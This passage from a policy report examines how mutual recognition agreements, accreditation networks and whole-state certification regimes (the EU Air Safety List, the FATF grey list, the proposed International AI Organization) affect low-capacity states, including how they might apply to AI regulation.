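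For these countries, unchecked imports are probably the bigger concern. Food exporters that can't meet strict standards sell where standards are looser, and AI companies may do the same. A developer whose hiring software doesn't meet European rules could offer it in a country where nobody checks. How often this happens is unknown. The incentive is the same as for the rubber that Burundi sends to Peru, except that here the low-capacity state is the buyer.

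If a poor country introduces its own test, foreign suppliers bear the fixed cost and will weigh it against what the market is worth. Even in Switzerland, a rich country, importers bought less and paid more when Swiss pesticide limits were stricter than those in their suppliers' countries. A chatbot company that earns almost nothing in Tanzania might withdraw rather than pay for a safety test in Kiswahili. It would have more reason to stay if Kenya and Uganda accepted the same test.

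## Which countries get their test results recognised abroad?

Mutual recognition agreements on conformity assessment are meant to get a safety test's result accepted in several countries, so that a supplier can spread the cost of the test over more customers. More than 130 existed by 2016, and OECD members had initiated most of them, according to the OECD working paper *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016).

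### How governments come to trust foreign certifiers

Suppose Kenya and the EU wanted an agreement of this kind for kettles and other electrical goods. It would take roughly five steps:

1. Negotiators choose the product sectors and list the laws and tests that the agreement covers in each.
2. Each government designates certifiers on its own territory. Kenya would name a laboratory that knows the EU's rules for kettles.
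3. Each side satisfies itself that the other's certifiers are competent. Regulators exchange information, hold training seminars and sometimes visit each other.
4. The authorities accept the certificates. If a Kenyan laboratory has certified a kettle against EU rules, it goes on sale in Europe without a second test.
5. A joint committee maintains the agreement and may have to approve the certifiers again when either side changes its law.

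Neither side changes its safety requirements. If Kenya allows a thinner cable than the EU does, the manufacturer still has to make a separate kettle for Europe. Accepting the other country's requirements would go much further, because any kettle legal in Nairobi would be legal in Paris. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two examples of this for goods, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both depend on unusually close economic ties and shared institutions.

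The EU offers its neighbours another route. The partner first adopts EU rules in a sector, and the EU then accepts its certificates. By 2016 only Israel had concluded such an agreement, and it covered only manufacturing practice for medicines. Copying a rich neighbour's system can also reduce trade with other countries. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Disdier, Fontagné and Cadot of Mediterranean countries with EU trade agreements. Where these countries harmonised their testing procedures with the EU's, their trade with other developing countries suffered as much as it would have under a 38 per cent tariff.

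Building confidence can fail even between rich countries. In 1998 the EU and the United States concluded an agreement that covered six sectors and had support from senior politicians and business leaders. By 2016 only the parts on telecoms equipment and electromagnetic interference worked, and they covered about a fifth of the trade the negotiators had expected. American makers of electrical goods had opposed the agreement because a US certification rule for workplace equipment shielded them from foreign competitors. The rule survived, so European exporters still needed the extra certificate.

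### What happens to the countries left out

An agreement among some countries can also change what other countries sell to them. *Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2004) examines this effect for both harmonisation and mutual recognition.

Harmonisation could help one outsider and hurt another. In an invented example, three neighbouring countries have different safety standards for kettles, and two of them raise theirs to match the strictest. A foreign manufacturer now needs one design instead of three, but the 30,000 kettles it sells in each of those two countries cost more to make.

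| | Firm in a rich country | Firm in a developing country |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each separate design | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Saving from needing two fewer designs | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Extra production cost per kettle | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| Extra cost on 60,000 kettles | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Result | $94,000 better off | $4,000 worse off |

The example follows Chen and Mattoo's main assumption that more of the compliance cost is fixed for firms in rich countries, because they rely more on machinery. They assume firms in poorer countries use more labour, which adds to the cost of every unit. A World Bank survey gave this limited support, and they treated it as a hypothesis.

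To test this, they collected trade figures by industry for 42 countries from 1986 to 2001. The countries were 28 OECD members and the 14 developing countries outside the OECD that exported the most manufactured goods. They recorded which industries each EU harmonisation law and each mutual recognition agreement affected, and from what year. Their model then estimated how trade between each pair of countries changed in those industries, after allowing for anything that affected all of an exporter's or importer's trade in the industry that year.

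Some mutual recognition agreements have restrictive rules of origin, which limit recognition to products made in the member countries. Under the EU's agreements with Australia and New Zealand, a product from Malaysia would need a separate assessment for each market. The EU's agreements with the United States and Canada had no such restriction.

| Agreement among other countries | Change in exports from excluded rich countries | Change in exports from excluded developing countries |
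|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard, all importing countries | +34% | −16% |
| Harmonised standard, importers that were already strict | +57% | +5% |
| Harmonised standard, importers that probably had to tighten | +27% | −22% |
| Mutual recognition with restrictive rules of origin | −28% | −39% |
| Mutual recognition without them | +128% | +186% |

The harmonisation figures are the average effect per EU directive. Each directive also raised trade among the participating countries by about 30 per cent. Excluded developing countries lost sales only in markets that had tightened their rules, as the kettle example would suggest.

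The estimate in the last row of the table is too large to be the effect of the agreements alone. It includes the EU's agreement with the United States, most of which never worked properly, and the data end in 2001, when many of the agreements were only a few years old. When Chen and Mattoo allowed for changes over time in how closely each pair of countries was linked, the gain for outsiders from open agreements fell to about 29 per cent, and the loss under restrictive ones grew to about half. They did not separate rich outsiders from developing ones in this check.

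The result for harmonisation has some outside support. Correia de Brito and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Reyes used data on American firms that sold electronics to the EU. Reyes concluded that Europe's switch to international standards increased exports from rich countries on balance and reduced those from developing ones, and attributed this more to tougher competition from new exporters than to compliance costs. In the abstract of a later version of the original paper, Chen and Mattoo (2008) write more cautiously that harmonisation "may reduce" the exports of excluded countries, without distinguishing rich from poor.

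Mattoo restated the original finding in 2013, when the EU and the United States were starting talks on a trade deal, and cited the $670 million forecast for African food exports in support. The later figures on groundnuts do not support that forecast. The sample behind the original finding also leaves out the states with the least capacity, since its 14 developing countries accounted for more than 80 per cent of manufactured exports from outside the OECD. A country that exports almost no manufactured goods has less to lose from other countries' agreements, but it may also find it harder to start exporting.

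Chen and Mattoo proposed that trade law forbid restrictive rules of origin in these agreements. Correia de Brito and colleagues found few agreements with such rules, so the worst case in the table is probably uncommon.

### How much the members gain

Estimates of how much members gain vary widely. The European Commission's *Survey on Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRAs)* (2023) cites research that the agreements raise exports by 15 to 40 per cent and make small and medium-sized firms up to 50 per cent more likely to export. The figures come from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, and the survey was partly meant to promote the agreements.

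The OECD working paper gives a less favourable account of mutual recognition agreements. Of the nine studies it reviews that used interviews, surveys or cases, six found a clear increase in trade and three found little or none. Two of three statistical studies found an increase. Results were weak because governments had not carried out the agreement, rules of origin limited it, or a developing country lacked the laboratories to use it. Some later research found that trade agreements with commitments on technical barriers increased trade by about 7 per cent, and that harmonising the requirements themselves increased trade more than mutual recognition did.

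Repeated testing is usually a small part of what foreign rules cost an exporter. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite an estimate that regulatory barriers added about 21 per cent to the cost of selling American goods in the EU. They think duplicate testing and certification made up no more than a few percentage points of this, because differences in the rules caused most of the burden. In telecoms equipment, where the EU's agreement with the United States worked, the estimated barriers were still 19 to 23 per cent.

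A Kenyan kettle maker could therefore gain less from an agreement than the Commission's figures suggest. But the estimate does not fully count delays, and a firm whose samples spend months in a foreign laboratory may lose a whole selling season.

### Why the EU's seven partners are all rich

In July 2023 the EU had mutual recognition agreements with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States, all high-income countries. Japan's agreement covers electrical products, telecoms equipment, and practices in laboratories and medicine factories, while New Zealand's also includes machinery, medical devices and pressure equipment, according to an OECD list. The European Medicines Agency's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)* explains that the agreements let regulators rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories.

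In March 2026, the EU and Australia finished negotiating a trade deal that takes a newer approach to test reports for electrical and mechanical goods. According to DFAT's *Annex 8-A Conformity Assessment* (2026), Australia would accept a report from any EU certifier whose accreditation body belongs to the worldwide accreditation arrangements, without approving each certifier beforehand. It could suspend acceptance if it doubted a certifier's competence. The text excludes many higher-risk products, including medical devices, toys, lifts and some machinery, and it will not bind either side until both have completed their legal procedures.

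No law reserves these agreements for rich countries. Correia de Brito and colleagues identify conditions for success that a low-capacity state will find hard to meet:

- **Cost.** Negotiations take up the time of specialists and senior officials, and the upkeep continues for years. Japan found the public cost high enough to choose another method for some products, approving individual foreign certifiers itself. By 2016 it had approved seven.
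- **Trust.** The importing country must have confidence in the partner's accreditation system and laboratories.
- **Trade volume.** The agreement pays off only if enough goods cross the border in the sectors it covers.
- **Similar rules and conditions.** Regulators cooperate more easily when their objectives, technology and level of development are alike.

Trade volume and trust probably matter most, and they reinforce each other. A country that exports few kettles has little reason to pay for a laboratory to test them, and without one it has no test results for a partner to recognise. Similar incomes don't guarantee recognition, as the failures between the EU and the United States show, and they aren't strictly necessary. Japan has agreements on electrical products with Thailand and the Philippines, and New Zealand has one with China. Thailand, the Philippines and China are poorer than their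 partners, but they make large quantities of electrical goods.

Mattoo expects few developing countries to join agreements with rich ones because the two groups have different preferences on safety and the environment. That reason applies better to agreements that harmonise rules than to agreements that recognise test results. Under the second kind, Kenya could keep its own rules for kettles.

Some rich countries, including Britain, South Korea and Singapore, were also missing from the EU's list in 2023. When the Commission asked European certifiers which new partners they would like, Britain, China, Brazil, Morocco, Egypt and South Africa were among those that attracted above-average interest, and Nigeria attracted less. The published results name no low-income country. Only 59 certifiers replied, about 6 per cent of those in the EU, and they were presumably thinking of where their clients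 sell.

### A wider arrangement that binds fewer governments

Accreditation bodies have a much larger network. For decades it consisted of two arrangements, one under the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for laboratories and inspection, and one under the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has replaced both organisations and now advises regulators to refer to its own arrangement in laws that mention the old ones.

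Before an accreditation body joins, evaluators from other members check that it meets the international standard for its work, and the checks continue afterwards. The International Accreditation Forum's *IAF MLA Report 2024* (2025) counts 86 accreditation bodies from 100 economies. ILAC had 116 signatories for 118 economies at about the same time. Economies outnumber members because several countries can share one body.

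Some of the poorest countries have gained recognition by sharing an accreditation body. Eight West African states share SOAC, which joined the ILAC arrangement in May 2022, according to UNIDO's *International Recognition* (2022). It had also joined the IAF arrangement by 2024. In southern Africa, SADCAS (2021) describes itself as the accreditation body for 13 countries that have none of their own. Yemen belongs to a Gulf accreditation body listed by ILAC.

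At least nine low-income countries take part through these three bodies: Burkina Faso, Guinea-Bissau, Mali, Niger, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique and Yemen. They make up more than a third of the roughly two dozen low-income economies in ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026). Togo, which also belongs to SOAC, is not counted because the World Bank moved it to a higher income group in July 2026, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Who moves up and why* (2026). Ethiopia has its own accreditation body in the network but currently has no income classification.

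Membership in the network is less valuable than an agreement between governments, because it does not oblige any government to accept a certificate. It also covers only certain kinds of work. When SOAC joined the IAF arrangement, its recognition covered only product certification and the ISO 9001 quality standard. A country can also belong to the network while having hardly any accredited laboratories.

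European law requires authorities in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) to accept reports from certifiers accredited by one of the area's own accreditation bodies, if that body has passed the European evaluation (European co-operation for Accreditation, *EA MLA report 2024*, 2025). A laboratory in Burkina Faso with SOAC accreditation may be just as good, but this rule gives it no right to acceptance in Europe. Under the TBT Agreement, importing governments are to accept foreign results where possible, which leaves the decision with them.

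Some governments accept results from countries with which they have no agreement. Canada recognises American accreditation bodies to assess laboratories in India, Indonesia and Ukraine, among other countries, according to ISED's *List of Recognized Accreditation Bodies for Non-MRA Countries*. Hong Kong has accepted all telecoms certifiers accredited in the countries of APEC, an Asia-Pacific economic forum. These methods are cheaper than negotiating an agreement and could benefit a low-capacity state with at least one good laboratory, but the importing country can withdraw its acceptance more easily.

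### Certificates for AI

Article 39 of the EU AI Act (2024) lets a certifier outside the EU do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with its country and the certifier meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent level. Under Recital 127, the Commission should "actively explore" international instruments for this purpose and pursue mutual recognition agreements in particular. The recital helps to interpret the law but does not create duties, and it sets no deadline and does not specify which countries should come first.

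Most of the EU's existing agreements are more than 20 years old and cover only the sectors they list. Our Nairobi company's face-recognition system would not fit any sector in the agreements with Japan and New Zealand, so even those agreements would need to add AI before certifiers in the two countries could approve such a product. To build confidence, regulators would also need to compare how certifiers apply the rules, but the EU is still designating its own notified bodies and writing most of its standards.

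The joint tests run by the international network of AI safety institutes resemble the confidence-building stage, because staff from several countries test the same models and compare results. But the tests have little direct effect on recognition under Article 39, because the institutes mostly study advanced general-purpose models, which do not need assessment by a notified body. Kenya's membership of the network therefore does not bring a Kenyan certifier closer to recognition under the Act.

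Singapore has tried looser forms of cooperation. Its Digital Economy Partnership Agreement with Chile and New Zealand, signed in 2020, commits members to try to promote frameworks for trustworthy AI, but the clause does not require them to accept each other's test results. In 2023 Singapore and the United States published a comparison of AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, and the American framework for managing AI risks. Companies can use it to see which work counts towards both, but it does not certify them in either country.

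Recognition has advanced further for certificates of how companies manage AI. By September 2025 the Asia-Pacific accreditation arrangement included AI management systems, the subject of ISO/IEC 42001, according to APAC (2026). Kenya's accreditation body belongs to the global network and could in principle qualify for the same work. A European bank would then have more reason to trust a certificate issued in Nairobi, though it could still refuse it.

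For more than 20 years, the EU has had binding agreements to recognise test results with only a small group of countries. The first agreements on AI will probably involve some of the same countries, because they have the certifiers, the trade and the experience of working together. Accreditation is more open, and a low-income state can join through a shared regional body. However, Article 39 of the EU AI Act requires an agreement with the EU as well as a competent certifier.

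The effect on outsiders would depend on the terms. Suppose the EU and Japan agreed to recognise each other's AI certifiers. If the agreement had no restrictive rule of origin, the Nairobi company could have its system certified in Tokyo and avoid a queue in Europe. Otherwise, officials would need to decide where the system comes from, which could be hard if it had Kenyan developers, an American base model and servers in Ireland.

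Harmonised AI rules might also be better for exporters in poorer countries than harmonised rules for manufactured goods were. Chen and Mattoo's explanation for those exporters' losses depends on a higher cost per unit, but an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing. If Brazil and South Korea accepted the same technical file as the EU, the Nairobi company could prepare it once and spread the cost over three markets. It would still need enough money to prepare the file, and it would have to check that the system worked for borrowers in each country.

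## What happens to weak regulators when whole states are certified?

Under jurisdictional certification, an international body or a powerful importing country judges whether a state's whole regulatory system meets an international standard, and the judgment affects every firm in that state. Governments already treat airlines, ships and banks this way. By contrast, a Kenyan laboratory that Europe recognised would help Kenyan exporters even if the rest of Kenya's regulatory system were weak.

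### The International AI Organization

The best-known plan to certify states as AI regulators is the International AI Organization, which Trager and eleven colleagues from universities, think tanks and Microsoft proposed in 2023. It would set minimum standards for how governments regulate civilian AI, which excludes systems that states build for purposes such as defence and intelligence. To be certified, a state would need both suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them reliably.

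The plan is aimed mainly at frontier AI, though its designers think it could cover more. In their sketch, a certified state would license the development and release of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. They suggest a computation threshold of 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for "systemic risk". A state with no frontier developer and no large data centre would have few licences to issue, but it would still need the law and an authority that would notice if somebody opened such a data centre.

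Members would put pressure on uncertified states through trade. They would turn away those states' AI products, and could also refuse to sell them AI chips, models and other inputs. In the strongest version, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law to get a certificate. This requirement is meant to solve a common problem with international rules, that each government hopes others will punish violators so it doesn't have to. Punishment would be the default, and governments would have to act together to stop it. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could unravel if one or two large markets left.

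The condition also gives weak states more work. If Kenya were certified and Uganda were not, Kenyan officials would have to identify Ugandan products that contain AI and keep them out. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

If Kenya failed certification and the rules covered ordinary business software, our Nairobi company would lose its European bank however good its credit-scoring model was. Under one version of the import rule, which depends on where the AI was trained, the company might get around the ban by training its model on rented computers in a certified country. That would not help under another version, which depends on the whole supply chain.

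### Monitoring as a service

Trager and colleagues expect developing states to join at low cost. They assume that the United States and China can build capable AI regulators but that many smaller or poorer states cannot. If such a state asked, the organisation would inspect that state's AI firms itself, saving the government the cost of setting up a technical agency, keeping it up to date and protecting the sensitive data it collects. Each inspection should cost less because one team would serve many countries. The organisation could also lend experts to governments that wanted to build their own agency.

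This would relieve a low-capacity state of the most expensive part of the work. The state would still have to pass the laws, and its own authorities and courts would have to punish firms that failed an inspection. Trager and colleagues do not estimate what the service would cost or say who would pay for it, and they list it as an optional element of the regime.

Inspectors would also see much more in some countries than in others. To protect trade secrets, states with leading developers would supervise those developers themselves, and might recommend a standard to the organisation without giving the technical reason for it. A poor state that used the service would therefore open its firms to international inspectors who would not see the strongest models, and it might have to enforce rules whose basis it could not examine. Trager and colleagues worry more that less advanced states might use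 the organisation to learn technological secrets.

They want states without frontier AI on the governing board, but also suggest reserving seats for the most advanced states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. A small group could start the scheme and admit others later. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, imagine it starting with "just a few major players", whose trade policies would give other countries a reason to join. A country could therefore face the trade penalty before it had any influence over the standard.

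No such organisation existed by December 2026, so the best evidence of how it might treat weak regulators comes from the regimes it would copy. One is the International Maritime Organization, which audits governments' compliance with shipping rules; ports can detain or turn away ships from states that fall short. The effects on poor states are better documented in the aviation and anti-money-laundering regimes.

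### Audits by ICAO, bans by others

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits how well governments supervise their airlines, airports and air traffic services, and publishes the results. The audits cover, among other things, aviation law, staff licensing and whether the authorities resolve safety problems. ICAO leaves airline bans to national governments and the EU, which base them partly on its audits.

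The US Federal Aviation Administration rates countries, not airlines. It can bar all airlines from a country that fails, but it usually lets existing flights continue and blocks new ones. India received the lower of the two ratings in January 2014 and regained the higher one in April 2015. Mexico held the lower rating from May 2021 to September 2023. Both countries have large aviation industries and the means to hire inspectors.

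The EU's Air Safety List, created in 2006, is stricter. A listed airline may not fly to, from or over the EU, and if a country's aviation authority cannot meet its international duties, the EU can list every airline certified there. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers* (2021), officials judge countries by ICAO's standards, which are sometimes less stringent than the EU's own. They use ICAO's audits, American assessments and inspections of foreign aircraft. The country can submit documents and ask for a hearing, but the committee that advises on the decision consists of experts from EU member states. Listed countries therefore have no seat on it, although they took part in ICAO, which wrote the standards.

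In June 2025 the EU had bans on 142 airlines from 17 states because of weak oversight. A year later the figures were 126 airlines and 16 states because Kyrgyzstan had come off the list, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). Including 22 Russian airlines and six individual airlines from other countries, the total was 154.

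Suleiman (2026), in *These are all the carriers banned from flying in Europe*, names the 16 states. Twelve are in Africa: Angola, Tanzania, Sudan, Sierra Leone, Liberia, Libya, Eritrea, Djibouti, Equatorial Guinea, São Tomé and Príncipe, and the two Congos. The others are Afghanistan, Armenia, Nepal and Suriname. Ten of the 16 were on the UN's list of least developed countries at the time. The EU's Air Safety List had 15 states in November 2021, including 14 of these 16, so one state left and two joined in nearly five years. The Democratic Republic of Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone have been on the list since its first edition.

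Tanzania is the hardest of these cases to explain. ICAO had given its oversight system a score of 67.3 per cent, which the Tanzanian authority called above the world average. The EU banned the national carrier, Air Tanzania, in December 2024 (European Commission, 2024) and extended the ban to all Tanzanian airlines in June 2025. The two results may be consistent, because the ICAO score is an average over many subjects, and a state can have good laws and well-run airports but too few people checking its airlines. Still, a government that does reasonably well in the international audit and then loses its access to Europe may not know which standard it has to meet. AI could have the same problem, since Trager and colleagues would let leading states run their own checks on top of the organisation's certificate, though they note that some forms of this might make the certificate less valuable.

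### Twenty years on the list

Kyrgyzstan is the latest success for the EU list. *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (Times of Central Asia, 2026) reports that in September 2006 European experts found that the country's aviation authority lacked the capacity to enforce international safety standards. Most of the airlines they inspected held Kyrgyz certificates but had their main place of business elsewhere, presumably because the certificates were easy to obtain. A month later the EU banned every airline certified in the country.

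The last stage took less than a year. Kyrgyzstan revised its aviation law and wrote new rules for certifying airlines. It reassessed every airline between December 2025 and February 2026, which cut the number of valid certificates from 21 to eight. A European team visited in March 2026 and made 23 observations. The aviation authority had dealt with 19 of them by the time the EU's experts met in May, but staff training and record-keeping were still uneven. The EU will keep monitoring the authority, and member states are to prioritise inspections of Kyrgyz aircraft. Direct flights have not started, because the state-owned airline that plans to fly to Germany does not expect its aircraft until March 2027.

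The ban led to the reform the EU wanted, but only after almost 20 years. Trager and colleagues cite Kyrgyzstan as an example of successful international help because ICAO and several governments sent experts after a 2016 audit. However, the European ban outlasted that project by years.

Other countries regained partial access earlier. The EU listed all Indonesian airlines in 2007, readmitted seven over the following years and cleared the rest in 2018, as International Airport Review's *European Commission removes all airlines from Indonesia from EU Air Safety List* reported. The Philippines had been on the list since 2010 when the EU readmitted Philippine Airlines in 2013. The European Commission's *Commission updates the European safety list of banned airlines* described the list that year as a possible "wake-up call" for countries. TAAG Angola Airlines and Heli Malongo are the only Angolan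 airlines allowed to fly to Europe. These exceptions give a careful firm in a weak state a way to gain access to a foreign market, which the Appellate Body found missing in the American shrimp law.

It is less clear whether the bans have made flying safer. The European Commission's page on the *EU Air Safety List* describes the list as a strong preventive tool, since countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to stay off it. This is plausible but hard to check, as a country that reforms in time never appears on the list. The Commission offers no comparison of accidents in listed and unlisted countries. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite a many thousandfold increase in passengers. But engines, navigation and pilot training also improved greatly over that period, and we cannot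 tell from these figures how much of the decline came from audits and how much from these improvements.

The EU Air Safety List protects European travellers most directly, because they no longer board a listed airline in Europe. A passenger on a domestic flight in the Democratic Republic of Congo gets much less from it, since the ban does not ground that flight or pay for an inspector. A listed airline may also lose bookings outside Europe. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) reports that only 8 per cent of Europeans would still book with one. A banned airline can keep selling seats to Europe if it hires aircraft and crew from an approved one, so the country may keep its air link while much of the income goes to the foreign company. If the aviation authority depends on fees from local airlines, it may lose money just when it needs more inspectors.

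### How the grey list works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. South Africa is the only African state among its roughly 40 members. Most other countries take part through regional bodies. Evaluators compare each country's laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations and assess 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities actually confiscate criminals' money.

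A country with poor results normally has a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF may place it under "increased monitoring", known as the grey list, and agree an action plan with deadlines. Inspectors visit once the government has completed the plan, and the FATF then decides whether to remove the country from the list. A harsher black list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which relays a US Treasury notice. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to apply stricter checks to Myanmar.

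Rich countries end up on the grey list too. In October 2026 the FATF removed Monaco and Bulgaria, an EU member, from the list, along with Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Most of the damage from grey-listing comes from banks that demand more documents, delay payments or drop clients whose business is not worth the extra checks, though the FATF does not ask banks to cut off a grey-listed country. The EU adds to the pressure with its own list of high-risk countries. The European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* describes drawing up this list as the Commission's legal duty. The FATF grey-listed Kenya in February 2024, and the EU added it to its own list in 2025. A European bank that bought credit-scoring software from our Nairobi company would then have had to check the payments more closely, although the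 software has nothing to do with money laundering.

### What grey-listing costs

The most quoted estimate comes from a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Kida and Paetzold. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, using machine learning to choose among many possible control variables. After grey-listing, inflows of foreign capital fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. For an economy of $50 billion, this would be $3.8 billion a year, possibly most of what the country normally receives.

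Other studies have found smaller effects. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) examined records of international transfers between banks and found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments, while the number they sent did not change. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found no reliable average effect on cross-border bank flows.

The studies measure different things, so they could all be right. A country might receive slightly fewer payments and still lose a few very large investments. But 7.6 per cent may be too high, because countries often join the list during a war, a corruption scandal or a financial crisis, and investors may leave for those reasons instead. Control variables can correct only for the problems that researchers have measured. Grey-listing probably does cost poorer countries money, but the IMF figure is not a reliable forecast for any particular country.

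Evidence that the pressure changes laws is stronger. Morse (2019) found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing sooner than others, and that the effect was greater where the country's banks had closer ties abroad. Trager and colleagues cite the FATF's own figures, according to which 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012.

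That rise supports the claim that whole-state certification leads states to adopt rules. It is weaker evidence that less money is laundered, and Trager and colleagues themselves warn that trends in laundering are hard to assess. The FATF also revised its recommendations and its evaluation method at the start of that period, so the two percentages do not come from identical tests. In the same 2022 report, it found that countries did much worse at making the rules work than at adopting them. A government with a small budget can copy a law fairly cheaply, but training investigators to follow money through a chain of companies takes much longer.

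### The 2024 change for the poorest countries

In October 2024 the FATF changed how it chooses countries for the review that can lead to grey-listing. It used to prioritize countries with financial sectors above $5 billion, which included many poor countries with small banks. It now prioritizes its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion.

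The FATF no longer prioritizes a country on the UN's list of least developed countries unless its members agree that the country poses a significant risk. Even then, the country can have up to two years to improve before a possible listing, compared with one year for other countries.

The FATF made the change because its lists had filled up with countries that mattered little to international money laundering. A small, poor country can have very weak controls and still be an unattractive place to hide a billion dollars, because its banks are too small to take in that much money unnoticed. Listing such a country took up the time of reviewers and of the few officials there who understood the subject, and it could cut ordinary people and businesses off from foreign banks.

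The new approach did not help countries that were already far into the process. Laos and Nepal, both least developed countries at the time, joined the grey list in February 2025 after evaluations under the previous round. The exemption also depends on how much a country threatens the rest of the world. The exemption reduces the penalty but does not provide investigators, and a country whose own citizens suffer from corruption and fraud may now face less pressure to act.

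### Countries that can reform and countries that cannot

Some governments on these lists could comply but were slow to do so, while others lacked both the staff and the money. The time a government spent on a list roughly indicates which group it belonged to.

| State | Regime | Listed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Lower US aviation rating | January 2014 | April 2015 |
| Tanzania | FATF grey list | October 2022 | June 2025 |
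| Mozambique | FATF grey list | October 2022 | October 2025 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | FATF grey list | October 2022 | October 2026 |
| Indonesia | EU Air Safety List | 2007 | 2018 |
| Kyrgyzstan | EU Air Safety List | October 2006 | June 2026 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | EU Air Safety List | 2006 | Still listed in June 2026 |
| Yemen | FATF grey list | 2010 | Still listed in 2025 |

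Poverty alone does not explain the pattern. Tanzania left the FATF's grey list in the same month that the EU banned all Tanzanian airlines. The Democratic Republic of Congo completed its FATF plan in four years but has not satisfied the EU's aviation experts in 20 years. One reason may be that the FATF gives a country a written plan with dates. Another is that much of a FATF plan consists of passing laws, writing guidance and setting up offices, whereas an aviation authority has to employ engineers and pilots who check aircraft year after year, and airlines elsewhere can pay those people far more.

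Being on the FATF's grey list penalizes Yemen but gives it almost no incentive to reform. The FATF decided in 2014 that the government had substantially completed its action plan on paper, but inspectors could not visit because of the security situation, and the country cannot leave the list without a visit. No further reform by the finance ministry would have changed this. The FATF put Vietnam on notice in October 2026 for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). Vietnam has a much larger administration and economy than Yemen, so more pressure might well produce results there.

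Pressure seems to build capacity when a state has something to gain abroad, can afford the reform and knows exactly what it has to do, as was the case in India, Indonesia and, eventually, Kyrgyzstan. When a state is at war, or has few flights or foreign investors to lose, a listing mainly informs outsiders and raises costs for firms that may have done nothing wrong. A traveller in Kinshasa still benefits from knowing which airlines European experts distrust, even if the Congolese authority never improves.

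How the International AI Organization would treat a weak state depends on what its standards required. A duty to license frontier developers would resemble the FATF's legal reforms and would put little burden on a country with no such developers. A duty to keep testing the AI systems that people use would be more like supervising airlines, because it needs specialists whom foreign companies would like to hire. The proposal mentions some lead time before states must enforce the trade restrictions, but it has no exemption for the least developed countries like the one the FATF introduced a year later, and no equivalent of the EU's exceptions for individual airlines.

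Monitoring as a service is meant to fill this gap, and it might be enough for a willing government with few AI firms. However, the organisation would inspect firms only at the state's request, so our Nairobi company could not ask for an inspection itself if the Kenyan government had not signed up.

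## Does leaving low-capacity states out make AI safety rules weaker?

States that fail certification can lose trade and investment, but the countries that certify them may lose something too. If AI safety rules leave out states that cannot test or supervise AI, dangerous activity there could harm people everywhere, including in the countries that wrote the rules. This is the coverage argument for including low-capacity states:

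1. AI systems, and the harm they cause, cross borders easily.
2. Dangerous activity can therefore move to a state outside the rules, or start there.
3. A low-capacity state outside the rules will probably not stop it.
4. The rules would therefore protect everyone better if such states took part.

Few people dispute that AI crosses borders or that weak authorities miss some dangerous activity. Whether that activity can move or start anywhere is less clear, because the answer differs for developers, open-weight models and criminals. The claim that excluding low-capacity states weakens safety rules also assumes that those states could enforce the rules if they joined. The FATF's record suggests that many would struggle to do so.

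### Developers, downloads and criminals

In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move to countries with looser rules, but gives no example of an AI developer that has. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, also expects companies to look for permissive jurisdictions, and cites American stem-cell research, which fell behind after the United States restricted it in 2001. Roger Pedersen, a prominent scientist who left, moved from California to Cambridge, England, which had looser rules but also excellent laboratories. An AI developer that moved would similarly need chips, electricity and engineers, which low-capacity states mostly lack.

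Moving also doesn't help a company avoid rules that depend on where it sells, such as the EU AI Act's. Licences for training a model, like those Trager and colleagues propose, would give a company more reason to leave, but it would be more likely to move to a rich country outside the scheme than to a poor one.

Open-weight models are a better reason to worry about leaving low-capacity states out. After a developer releases one, people in any country can remove its safeguards with a little further training. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 scientists, rates the developer's ability to limit misuse at that point as "almost none". Governments would struggle to find the users because a handful of rented chips can run a fairly large model.

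The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at about three months in early December 2026, based on benchmark scores. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability and its developer blocks access to that ability, an open-weight model without effective safeguards may have it within a year.

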